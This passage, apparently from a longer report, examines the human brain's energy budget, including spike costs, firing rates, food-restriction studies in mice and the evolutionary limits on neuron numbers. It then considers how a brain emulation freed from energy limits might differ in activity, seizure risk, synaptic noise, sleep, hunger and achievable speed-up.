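The first two rows differ mainly because of how often the neurons fire. Signalling uses more energy as the firing rate rises, while upkeep and resting voltages use about the same amount at any rate. Howarth and colleagues assumed 4 spikes a second for each neuron, and Lennie arrived at a rate 25 times lower. The share for upkeep is also uncertain, with published estimates ranging from 25% of total energy in rodent grey matter to 50% in the whole brain. Researchers still rely on such budgets. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), for example, uses the same 4 spikes a second and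 nearly the same shares as Howarth and colleagues to estimate how much energy learning uses in a simulated network.

### How much firing the cortex can afford

Lennie began with the cortex's total energy supply and worked out how many spikes it could pay for. The human cortex weighs about 475 grams, each gram uses 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute, and each glucose molecule yields about 30 of ATP:

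475 × 0.40 × 30 = 5,700 micromoles, or 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute

Drugs that block the sodium pumps cut the brain's energy use by about half, so Lennie estimated that the pumps use 1.7 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute. Maintaining the resting voltages of 19 billion neurons and a similar number of glia takes 1.3 × 10^21 of these, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 to pump back the ions that spikes and synapses have moved.

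To find the cost of one spike, he scaled up the 2001 figures for the rat. A human cortical neuron has about 10 centimetres of axon within the grey matter and 17,500 synapses, half of which he assumed would fail to release transmitter on any given spike. The currents at the other half cost 1.2 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. Carrying the spike along the axon and dendrites costs 9.2 × 10^8, and releasing and recycling transmitter about 2 × 10^8. The total is about 2.4 × 10^9, of which 2.2 × 10^9 goes to the sodium pumps. The affordable rate is therefore

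3.9 × 10^20 / (60 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

or one spike every six seconds. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 a second, as a strong signal. The budget can support that rate in only 1 neuron in 312, and only if all the others are silent. An average of 1.8 spikes a second across the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body.

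Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all allow more spikes. He made synapses less reliable, fibres thicker and the glucose supply larger, insulated a quarter of the axons with myelin, a fatty sheath, and gave the pumps 60% of the energy. The rate rose to 0.94 spikes a second, enough for about 1 neuron in 53 to signal strongly. He concluded that no single source of error has a large effect. His supplement gives some reason to doubt this, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the pumps use 40% of the cortex's energy, the maximum rate falls to 0.02 spikes a second, and at 60% it rises to 0.30. Published measurements cover that whole range.

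Mammalian spikes were later found to be more efficient than the squid's. Replacing the squid's factor of 4 with 1.24 reduces the energy needed to carry a spike from 9.2 × 10^8 to about 2.9 × 10^8 ATP molecules. Because synaptic currents still need energy, the average firing rate the brain can sustain rises only from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second, or 1 strongly active neuron in 230.

Lennie's rate is harder to reconcile with recordings. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine that human neurons fire about 4 times a second on average. If each spike used as much energy as Lennie calculated, that rate would take three times as much energy as the cortex uses for everything. Either most human neurons fire much less often than the ones researchers record, or spikes use much less energy than he calculated. The first explanation is plausible, since electrodes detect active neurons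 more easily than silent ones. Lennie also points out that human cortex uses only a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, although he estimates that a human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat spike.

His exact figure is therefore uncertain, but his broader conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if neurons averaged 4 spikes a second, only 8% of them could fire at 50 spikes a second at once.

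### Computation and communication

Budgets of this kind divide energy use by cell process, but Levy and Calvert (2020) divided it by purpose in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*. They estimated that computation in the cortex uses 0.2 watts and that long-distance communication uses over 20 times as much. In their 2021 version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, the figures are 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, or 35 times as much. These figures measure energy delivered as ATP. Cells lose roughly half of the energy in glucose as heat when they make ATP, which is one reason the figures are so far below the brain's 20 watts.

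The result depends on what counts as computation. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on the work, describes communication as moving information from one place to another unchanged, as the optic nerve does, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating or predicting a hidden quantity from its inputs and encoding the result in the time between its spikes. They count both the spikes and the release of transmitter as communication.

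The ratio depends on how computation is defined. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) used a narrower definition and attributed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication. Counting all the currents at receiving synapses as computation would give communication a much lower share, since Howarth and colleagues attribute half of all signalling energy to the receptors there. The figure of 0.1 watts is best read as the power used for one carefully defined operation. The brain could not think on that power alone, because its neurons would have no way to use each other's results. Similarly, the computers described earlier need far more resources to store and move an emulation's data than to do its arithmetic.

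### Energy and the number of neurons

Energy may also have limited how many neurons a brain could have. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared the brains of three rodent and three primate species, including humans. The number of neurons varied 1,213-fold, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold and was unrelated to brain size. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would use 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, slightly above the usual estimate. On this account, the human brain uses 20% of the body's energy simply because it has so many neurons.

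A neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum. The rule still works for whole brains because the ratio of cortical to cerebellar neurons is fairly constant across mammals.

Six species are a small sample, and energy use may be better measured per synapse than per neuron. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that energy use per synapse stays almost constant as a brain develops, even though the density of synapses changes greatly. By either measure, a brain with more neurons and synapses needs more food.

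Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel used the energy each neuron needs to argue that feeding time limited the brains of primates. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016) describe and dispute this argument in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*. In the original model, a primate's energy needs grow with its body mass to the power of 0.75, but the energy it can gather in an hour grows only with body mass to the power of 0.526. Larger primates must therefore feed for more of the day, and extra neurons add to that time. A species could get enough energy for a very large body or a very large number of neurons, but not both. Human ancestors supposedly escaped this limit by cooking, which gave them more energy from the same food.

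Cornélio and colleagues object that the exponent of 0.526 comes from ten primate species that eat mostly plants, whereas early humans also ate meat. They let the yield per hour vary independently of body size:

H × Q = 103 × M^0.75 + 6 × 10^-9 × N

Here H is hours spent foraging each day, Q is kilocalories gathered per hour, M is body mass in kilograms, excluding the brain, and N is the number of neurons. By this formula, a 70-kilogram human with 100 billion neurons needs about 3,100 kilocalories a day, only 600 of them for the brain. Gathering that much takes 12 hours at 250 kilocalories an hour but 4 hours at 750. The number of neurons matters less than how efficiently the animal finds food. A 110-kilogram gorilla that lost 10 kilograms could support another 27 billion neurons on the same diet.

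The archaeological record also counts against cooking as the cause. Cornélio and colleagues found strong evidence of controlled fire only from about 790,000 years ago, when human ancestors already had brains about twice as large as those of the earlier australopiths.

These objections weaken the case for the proposed limit but don't refute it. The formula takes the yield per hour as given, but a high yield may have depended on tools, planning and co-operation, which require a capable brain. Food probably did make extra neurons hard to sustain for most primates, but there is little reason to think it set a precise maximum for humans.

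### Rest and mental effort

Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies of the brain's glucose use and concluded that demanding, goal-directed tasks raise its energy consumption by only about 5% above rest. *The restless brain* gives a similar figure and credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with first noticing, more than 50 years earlier, that tasks hardly affect the brain's total energy use.

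For a 20-watt brain, the 5% increase from mental effort is 1 watt, or about 20 kilocalories over a full day. That is about 1% of what a person eats in a day, so avoiding mental effort saves only a little energy. Padamsey argues in Quanta Magazine that the increase could still matter when food is short, because 20 days of constant effort would use an extra day's worth of brain energy.

Energy use changes more in individual brain regions than in the brain as a whole. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to watching a flickering pattern, according to measurements that Lennie cites. Consumption in the default mode network, a group of regions most active at rest, falls during a task and recovers afterward. Lennie infers that the brain has a fixed energy supply and must direct it to the regions that need it.

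The 5% figure fits this idea but does not prove it, since the total might also stay level if most tasks require little additional activity. Theriault et al. (2023) also point out that the brain meets part of its extra demand during tasks inefficiently. It breaks down some glucose without fully burning it with oxygen, which yields about 2 molecules of ATP per glucose molecule instead of about 30. A brain that was short of fuel at that moment would be expected to burn its glucose fully. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, argues that energy constrains the cortex strongly only when its blood supply is above or below a certain range, and only softly within it. The evidence is most consistent with a limit on the brain's long-term average energy use, with some freedom to exceed it locally for a while.

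The brain's high energy use at rest also shows that evolution did not simply minimise energy use. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that constant background activity keeps neurons ready to respond, so a small increase in energy produces a fast reaction. A brain with much sparser activity would use less energy but be slow to start a task. The neuroscientist Jordan Theriault speculates that most of the energy used at rest goes to predicting what the body will need next. If so, a faithful emulation would keep making these predictions whether or not it had a body.

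### Features attributed to scarce energy

Many features of the brain save energy, though they may have evolved for other reasons. Features that save energy but reduce performance are better evidence that limited energy shaped the brain, because they would be hard to explain if energy were plentiful.

Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026) describe examples of both in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. Fast-spiking neurons are inhibitory cells that fire at high rates and help to time the activity of their neighbours. In humans, 60 to 80% of them have myelin on their axons, compared with 25 to 40% in mice. Myelin reduces the energy each spike uses, but it also makes spikes travel faster, so larger brains might have needed it anyway. The human neurons also leak less current through their membranes, which saves energy but makes their voltage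 change more slowly. Additional channels restore some of the lost speed. Energy explains the reduced leak more convincingly than it explains the myelin, although a comparison between species cannot rule out other causes. Experiments can test the explanation more directly by restricting an animal's food and seeing which functions suffer, as one group has done with mice.

Limited energy explains well why neurons have a low average firing rate, even though this gives up a great deal of the brain's capacity. According to Padamsey, a neuron could fire up to about 500 times a second and would transmit the most information at about 250. It actually averages around 4, close to the rate that transmits the most information per molecule of ATP, which is somewhere below 10.

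Energy also affects how many neurons should take part in representing something. A circuit that has to represent 100 different things needs 100 neurons if one neuron stands for each, but only 15 if a pair does, because 15 neurons form 105 pairs. If each of n neurons uses energy R at rest, and each of the k active ones uses an additional A, the total is nR + kA. When A is six times R, pairs use far less energy than single neurons, at 27R compared with 106R. When A is 100 times R, single neurons use slightly less, at 200R compared with 215R. The more energy spikes use, the smaller the fraction of neurons that should be active. Lennie estimates that a strong signal uses over 100 times as much energy as rest, and that the most energy-efficient fraction is about 3%.

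But sparse activity can be explained without energy limits. Decades before Lennie's calculation, Horace Barlow had proposed on different grounds that the cortex uses very few active neurons at a time. Sparse codes also reduce redundancy in signals from the eyes. Energy is therefore a strong explanation for the limit on total firing but a weaker one for the exact pattern of activity.

Padamsey says that a spike arriving at a synapse triggers transmitter release only about 20% of the time. Most of a synapse's energy goes to the currents that follow a release, so each failure saves nearly all the energy that a successful transmission would use. A neuron with thousands of inputs can still receive the message when many of them fail. *Energy budgets govern synaptic precision and its regulation during plasticity* (2026) extends this energy-based explanation to synaptic precision in general.

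Unreliable synapses save less energy than might be expected. In Lennie's calculation, raising the failure rate from 20% to 80% only doubles the firing rate the energy supply can sustain, from 0.12 to 0.24 spikes a second, because carrying a spike along the axon takes the same energy whether or not the synapses respond. He also cites measurements in which synapses at body temperature failed less than 20% of the time when spikes were infrequent. Unreliability may also help memory. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes an artificial network with unreliable synapses that learned to recognise objects in images. Unreliability saved energy and helped the network learn new things without losing old ones. Saving energy probably explains part of the unreliability in the brain, but making every synapse in an emulation reliable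 could disturb its memory.

Axons within the cortex are only about 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres wide in both small and large mammals. The energy needed to send a spike is proportional to the axon's surface area, so halving the width of an axon of a given length halves the energy needed. Thin axons also conduct slowly, so they look like another case of lower performance in exchange for lower energy use.

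The argument changes for the cortex as a whole, where axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the volume. If axons of diameter d fill a fixed volume V, their total surface area is 4V/d, so making them thinner increases the total amount of membrane and the energy needed to run it. By Lennie's figures, if human axons and dendrites were 25% thicker but filled the same space, the firing rate the energy supply could sustain would rise from 0.16 to 0.26 spikes a second. Thin axons fit more length, and hence more connections, into a limited space, so space explains their thinness better than energy does. Karbowski likewise relates their width to economical wiring and competition for room.

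**Selective attention.** Lennie suggests that attention, the ability to concentrate on some things and ignore others, is partly a way of managing energy. He calculates that if 3% of the neurons in an active area fire strongly, less than 10% of the cortex can be active at once, so something has to determine which part. The shift of energy away from the default mode network during tasks fits this suggestion.

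This is the weakest of the four cases. A person has one pair of eyes and hands, and would have to choose what to look at and what to do even with unlimited energy. Tasks also interfere with each other most when they need the same circuits, which is why people find it harder to follow two conversations than to listen to one while driving a familiar road. A shortage of energy across the whole cortex would not by itself produce that difference. Lennie claims only that energy limits total activity, not that it restricts people to one or a few tasks at a time.

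## What changes when the energy limit is removed

Moving a brain into a computer would immediately remove the limit on its energy supply, because most neural models leave out ATP. *Metaboplasticity* (Öner and Denktaş, 2025) attributes this omission to the difficulty of simulating a cell's energy use. In the fly model, for example, neurons never stop firing for lack of fuel.

A copy would not be more active than the original. Its thresholds, synaptic strengths and inhibitory connections come from a brain that evolved with little energy to spare, and they still keep firing low. In the fly model, a resting neuron fires only when about 160 synapses act together, however much electricity the computer has. Removing the energy limit therefore changes little until someone alters these parameters.

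### What leaving out ATP does to a model

Jaras, Orchard and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the role of local metabolic constraints on the structure and activity*, put the energy limit back. They gave each leaky integrate-and-fire neuron an ATP level, A, that changes over time:

dA/dt = K(A_H − A) + A_B − C

Here A_H is the level the cell normally maintains, K is how quickly it makes up a shortage, and A_B is the supply that covers upkeep and the resting voltage. C is the neuron's total consumption, which rises with every spike it fires or receives. A shortage changes the voltage the neuron returns to after a spike. It also slows learning, because the model multiplies any activity-driven strengthening of a synapse by e^(−η(A_H − A)/A_H), where η is the synapse's sensitivity to a shortage.

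When A equals A_H, this factor is 1 and the neuron behaves like an ordinary integrate-and-fire neuron. Leaving ATP out of the model therefore has the same effect as always keeping every neuron at its normal energy level. The copy never runs short of energy, but its neurons do no more than well-supplied neurons in a living brain.

An engineer with electricity to spare could let more neurons fire at once, make the synapses more reliable, or make the neurons' signals more precise.

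### The cost of a tenfold rise in firing

Suppose the engineer raises the average firing rate of the cortex tenfold. In Lennie's budget the cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, or 8.8 of its 20 watts, and only 13% of that depends on firing. In tissue, the cortex would then need

8.8 × (0.87 + 10 × 0.13) ≈ 19 watts

The extra 10 watts come to about 210 kilocalories a day. A well-fed person could eat that much, but the blood vessels would also have to deliver the extra energy to the brain. The increase would be larger if human neurons already fire as often as Howarth and colleagues assumed for the rat. Firing would then account for about 60% of the energy, and the cortex would need 56 watts.

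The effect on a computer depends on the program. The table compares the cortex with the earlier worked example, a whole brain whose neurons fire eight times a second.

| | Before | After a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, Lennie's budget | 9 watts | 19 watts |
| Human cortex, if firing takes 60% of its energy | 9 watts | 56 watts |
| Event-driven program, synapses only | 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
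| Event-driven program, total | 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Time-stepped program | 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s |

The time-stepped program does almost no extra work to run a more active brain, because it already updates every synapse at every step. For the event-driven program, memory matters more than arithmetic. Reading the synapses' data would take about 60,000 H100 chips instead of 6,000. That is roughly twice the 31,000 needed to store the data, so the electricity bill would rise from $19 million to about $37 million a year. Anyone who could afford the original emulation could probably afford this, so the main objections to a more active copy concern how its circuits work.

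### More neurons active at once

Having more neurons active at once would let the same set of neurons represent more things. For example, 15 neurons can form 105 different pairs but 6,435 different groups of seven. If Lennie is right that energy limits how much of the cortex can work at once, a copy could also keep regions active that a brain has to quiet during a demanding task.

The drawback is that larger groups overlap more. Two of those pairs share a neuron about a quarter of the time, whereas two groups of seven almost always share at least one, and about three on average. Overlap is a particular problem for memory, because changing a synapse to store one memory also affects others.

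A simple model that David Willshaw and colleagues published in 1969 shows how large this effect can be. Every neuron has a possible connection to every other, and all the connections start switched off. Storing a pattern switches on the connections among the neurons active in it. If a fraction f of the neurons is active in each pattern, a pattern uses a fraction f² of the connections, and half of them are on after about

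M = ln 2 / f²

patterns. That is about 6,900 patterns if 1% of the neurons are active, but only 69 if 10% are. As more connections fill up, recalling one pattern increasingly activates neurons that belong to others. Each of the denser patterns can hold about six times as much information, which makes up for little of the hundredfold drop. Real synapses vary in strength instead of being on or off, but models with graded synapses also store more patterns when activity is sparse.

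Sparse activity also suits vision. When Olshausen and Field trained a network to reconstruct natural images with few active units, the units came to respond to edges and bars, much as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, compared two ways of keeping activity sparse, limiting the number of active units and limiting their total activity. With the same number of active units, the best method of the first kind reconstructed images about five times as well. A few neurons firing vigorously also use less energy than many firing weakly. Where the code that uses less energy is also more accurate, removing the energy limit gives no reason to abandon it.

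An energy limit can help even an artificial network that did not evolve under one. A liquid state machine is a randomly connected network of spiking neurons, with a separate trained program that interprets their activity. *Energy Constraints Improve Liquid State Machine Performance* (2020) reports that such a machine performs better with an energy limit than without one. The cortex is not randomly connected, so this result only hints at what an emulated brain would lose without the limit.

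### Runaway excitation and seizures

Excitatory synapses make up 80 to 90% of all synapses in the cortex, a share that Karbowski found to be nearly constant across mammals. Neurons that excite each other can set off a chain reaction. If each spike causes an average of m further spikes, a single spike leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

spikes. The total is 10 when m is 0.9 and 20 when m is 0.95, and it has no limit when m reaches 1. In a network at 0.9, making every excitatory connection about 11% stronger would be enough to reach that point, unless inhibition also increased.

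The cortex may normally operate close to the threshold for synchronous firing. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) used the Blue Brain Project's model of a small block of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The model best matched recordings from living animals when its activity was just below this threshold. Raising the simulated calcium around the cells, which makes synapses release transmitter more often, pushed the network into synchronous firing. The calcium level that matches a living brain is hard to determine and probably changes with arousal, so nobody can say exactly how close a copy would be to the threshold.

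Synchronous firing of this kind across a large part of the brain is a seizure, and a model without metabolism lacks some of the brain's protection against seizures. Under intense firing, neurons rely more on glycolysis, the quick breakdown of glucose without oxygen. According to *Harnessing metabolic control for synaptic stability* (Ferrante, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), inhibiting glycolysis activates a protein that makes neurons and synapses less excitable. Rapid spiking can also run down a neuron's ion gradients because the pumps work slowly, as Karbowski notes, but most programs treat those gradients as constant.

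Metabolism can cause runaway neural activity as well as stop it. Öner and Denktaş simulated 5,000 neurons whose properties varied with temperature, which stood in for the energy supply. At the high end of the temperature range, activity spread through the network in seizure-like avalanches. Temperature is a crude substitute for ATP, but the result suggests that a circuit with more energy doesn't necessarily work better.

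An engineer could prevent seizures by raising inhibition along with excitation, but that would cancel much of the intended increase in firing. An emulation's operators could also stop the program during a seizure and return to a saved state, and the mind would lose only what it had experienced since the save.

### More reliable synapses

*Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) puts the probability that a spike triggers neurotransmitter release at between 0.2 and 0.8 for most synapses in the brain, with measurements in living animals towards the low end. In a program, this probability is a parameter that can be changed. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* already adjusts it in a 163,528-cell model of rat cortex so that the model's activity resembles that of a living animal.

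Raising the probability from 0.2 to 1 would multiply a neuron's average input by five and could well cause a seizure. The engineer would therefore have to make each synapse five times weaker. The average would then stay the same and only the noise would disappear. For n inputs that arrive together, each with release probability P, the noise is

standard deviation / mean = √((1 − P) / (nP))

With P at 0.2, this is 20% for 100 inputs and about 6% for 1,000, so perfect synapses would matter most to neurons that respond to a few inputs at a time.

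Whether less noise is better depends on the neuron's threshold. Noise sometimes prevents a spike that should have occurred if the average input is above the threshold, and causes some spikes that would not otherwise occur if it is below. Rusakov and colleagues conclude that synapses without noise would be best if every threshold were perfectly set, but that the thresholds can never all be right because learning keeps changing the synapses. Noise also lets a neuron respond to a wider range of inputs, which adjusting its threshold cannot do.

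Making all the synapses in an emulated brain reliable could make parts of it too quiet, unless someone also lowered the neurons' firing thresholds. *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak* compares two versions of a neuron in a model of the cat's visual cortex. Both received the same total input, one through reliable synapses and the other through unreliable ones. The average voltage stayed below the firing threshold in both, so the neuron fired only when a random fluctuation carried its voltage above it. The unreliable synapses produced larger fluctuations and therefore more spikes.

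The possible gain from removing synaptic noise is also small. A neuron receives about 1,000 times as much information as its own spikes can carry, so Rusakov and colleagues expect the loss from noise to be small compared with what the neuron already discards. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* cites a calculation by Levy and Baxter in which synapses' failures to release neurotransmitter save energy without reducing the information a neuron transmits. If that is right, eliminating the failures would not let the neuron transmit more information.

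Reliable synapses would not make the cortex predictable. Nolte and colleagues ran pairs of simulations of a cortical circuit from exactly the same state but with different random events. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs. When the team turned off the randomness and added a single spike in one neuron, the runs still diverged, but more slowly. Yet even with the randomness on, the circuit responded to input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, with spikes timed reliably to the millisecond. The brain can evidently respond precisely to such input even with unreliable synapses.

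Some researchers think the noise is useful. Kappel and Tetzlaff (2024), in *Synapses learn to utilize stochastic pre-synaptic release*, propose that a synapse's variability represents uncertainty about what the receiving neuron will do. Their evidence is a mathematical model, so this remains a hypothesis. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes the artificial network mentioned earlier, in which unreliable synapses protected old memories. In that network, unreliability saved energy only when each synapse could learn its own release probability. With one fixed probability for all synapses, the network used more energy than one with perfectly reliable synapses. If the brain's synapses are tuned in this way, their release probabilities are part of what it has learned, and setting them all to 1 would erase that information.

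The noise need not come from the synapses, however. Moreno-Bote (2014), in *Poisson-Like Spiking in Circuits with Probabilistic Synapses*, found that random release at synapses is enough to explain the irregular firing seen in the cortex. But *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* proposes that a network with no random parts can supply the irregular activity that probabilistic computation needs. An engineer might therefore be able to replace one source of noise with another, after finding out which functions depend on the noise.

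### More precise signals

The best experimental evidence on what energy does for the brain comes from underfed mice. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) kept adult male mice at 85% of their normal weight for two to three weeks and compared them with mice that ate freely. They let all the mice eat until full before recording, which separated the effects of long-term food scarcity from those of hunger.

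Researchers recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice watching films of natural scenes. Excitatory currents were 29% smaller in underfed mice than in controls, so pumping the ions back took 29% less ATP. The neurons still fired just as often. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the underfed cortex used energy more slowly.

Two changes in the underfed mice's neurons kept the firing rate up. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold. Both changes also amplified random fluctuations and made small inputs more likely to trigger a spike. A neuron in the visual cortex responds best to edges at one angle, but in the underfed mice, each neuron fired across a 32% broader range of angles.

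This loss of precision affected what the animals could see. A computer analysing the neurons' activity could still tell an outdoor scene from one in the home cage, but it was worse at distinguishing similar scenes from the same place. The mice also learned to find a hidden platform in a water maze by choosing between two striped patterns. The two groups did equally well when the angles of the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but the underfed mice did worse at 7.5 degrees. The difference at 5 degrees was not statistically significant, so the behavioural evidence rests largely on one level of difficulty, tested in 28 animals.

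Fat cells release the hormone leptin in proportion to the body's fat, and the food-restricted mice had much less of it. After ten days of leptin supplements, the neurons of food-restricted mice were as precise as those of the controls. The cortex had therefore reduced its energy use in response to a signal about the body's reserves, not simply because it had run out of fuel.

*Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, supports this reading. Female mice lost the same proportion of their weight as males, but this took a 39% cut in food, compared with 27% for males. Their leptin fell by 28%, compared with 72% in males, and they showed no significant loss of precision.

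| Change with food restriction | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| Leptin | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
| Rate of ATP use in the visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
| Selectivity for angle | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

The females' results point in the same direction as the males', and the paper says a smaller effect can't be ruled out. The male data came mostly from the 2022 experiment, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm the original finding.

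The experiment compared mice given too little food with mice given enough, and showed that precision rises with energy use up to the normal level. It did not test whether using more energy than normal would increase precision further, which is the important question for an emulation. The control mice could eat as much as they liked, yet their neurons used no more energy than usual. That could mean that extra precision isn't worth having, or only that its benefit never outweighed the need for more food as the brain evolved.

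Evidence from overfed animals doesn't settle the question either. Technology Networks' *Long Periods of Calorie Shortage Send the Mouse Brain Into “Low-Power Mode”* reported that the researchers still wanted to study how leptin affects the brain in obesity. *Diet, Metabolism and Synaptic Function*, a review, reports that too many calories harm neurons and that moderate restriction can improve memory and plasticity in rodents. But overeating affects the brain partly through inflammation and other effects on the body, which an emulation would not have.

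An engineer could test this by reversing the mouse's changes in an emulation, with stronger excitatory currents, lower resistance and a resting voltage further from the threshold. But the recordings suggest that the gain would be limited. In well-fed mice, only 15% of the random variation in a neuron's voltage depended on its own voltage-sensitive mechanisms, the kind that food restriction amplified. Removing that 15% would leave the rest, most of which comes from other neurons. Much of this input may not be noise, since it can reflect attention, movement or expectations that the experimenters did not measure.

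Energy limits what a starving animal's brain can do, and an emulation would escape that limit. Starving fruit flies shut down a pathway they need for long-term memory. When researchers switched it back on, the flies could form long-term memories again, but more of them died. An emulated fly could keep the pathway on without that risk, but its memory would be no better than a well-fed fly's.

### Fatigue, sleep and hunger

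Tiredness may be part of how the brain regulates itself, so a faithful copy could still get tired even with unlimited electricity. Fatigue may also depend on substances that build up in tissue, and the copy would feel that part only if its modellers had included those substances.

Adenosine builds up in the brain as cells use ATP, and it makes people sleepy. Caffeine keeps them awake by blocking adenosine receptors. An emulation that doesn't simulate ATP would produce no adenosine, so modellers would have to set the level themselves. If they kept it low, the emulation might feel alert for much longer than a person.

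An emulation that felt alert would still need sleep. *Metabolic cost as an organizing principle for cooperative learning* (2012) cites the hypothesis that sleep adjusts the strength of synapses to limit the energy spikes use. Learning during the day strengthens many synapses, and sleep weakens them. An emulation could supply the energy for the extra spikes, but without sleep its synapses would keep growing stronger, and the network could drift towards the runaway activity described above. Sleep may also organise memories. In *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, sleep-like changes to the synapses of a simulated network helped it sort what it had learned into categories and save energy.

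A copy that could learn would therefore probably still need sleep, or its operators would have to run an equivalent process on its synapses. A copy with fixed synapses might need neither, but only because it could not form lasting memories.

Hunger is easier to remove, because most of its signals come from the body. An emulation without a stomach, blood sugar or fat reserves receives only the signals that its modellers choose to send. But if they included receptors for the hormone leptin and no leptin, the emulated brain might behave as if the body were starving, with permanently less precise vision and a constant desire to eat. They would have to supply leptin at the level of a well-fed person. They would also have to check the condition of the scanned brain, because if the person had eaten little during a long final illness, the synapses might already have been weakened to save energy.

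## How much faster an emulated brain could think

A faithful copy of a brain goes through the same steps of thought as the original, but the computer determines how long they take. Electronic parts work so much faster than neurons that some writers expect emulations to run at enormous speeds. Bostrom, in a passage reprinted by AI Impacts, compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor, whose clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, or 10 million times faster. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at least 2.5 million times faster.

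In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a future economy of brain emulations, which he calls ems. The chapter *Scales* estimates how fast they could run. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react to an input, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a computer could calculate a neuron's firing in 10,000 of these cycles, each firing would take 15 nanoseconds, and the emulation would run about a million times faster than a biological brain. This estimate depends directly on the assumed 10,000 cycles.

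### Why a chip's clock speed is not the speed of thought

These ratios compare single parts, but a processor needs many operations to update one neuron and usually has many neurons to update. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations of a small patch of cortex, including one in which each processor core handles some 700 neurons. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, such a core makes 7 million neuron updates for every second of brain time and, at the patch's firing rates, also processes more than 8 million spikes arriving at synapses. To run the model in real time, a 2-gigahertz core has about 130 clock cycles for each update or arriving spike. Matching the brain's speed therefore uses up most of the ten-million-fold advantage.

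Engineers could recover some of the advantage by giving every neuron its own circuit, as a brain does. But spikes would still take time to travel between circuits.

### Signal delays and the size of the machine

Suppose a brain works properly only if a signal can travel between its two most distant points and back within 10 milliseconds. If nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second, the brain can be up to 60 centimetres across. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the speed of signals in optical fibre as about 70% of the speed of light. With the same time limit, a computer using optical fibre could be up to about 1,050 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet.

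A computer that large could only run the brain at its natural speed. If the copy runs S times faster, the round trip has to take 10/S milliseconds, and the greatest possible width is

D = v × 0.01 / 2S

where v is the signal speed, here 210 million metres a second.

| Speed-up factor | Time for the round trip | Greatest width | Length of a 0.1-millisecond step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 milliseconds | 1,050 kilometres | 100 microseconds |
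| 100 | 100 microseconds | 10.5 kilometres | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 1 kilometre | 100 nanoseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 1 metre | 0.1 nanoseconds |

A large data centre fits within a kilometre, but the 31,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would take up more than a metre. Keith Henson, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*, doubts that large collections of computers could form a fast mind, because information about the current situation would not reach distant parts in time.

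The 10 milliseconds are a rough allowance. An emulation stores a delay for each connection, and a spike only has to reach the right chip before it is due. Engineers could therefore keep neurons joined by short-delay connections close together and use the long links for slower connections. They could not let spikes arrive late, because brains seem to depend on timing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites research showing that brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in volume, possibly because a few thick, fast axons make up for the longer distances in large brains.

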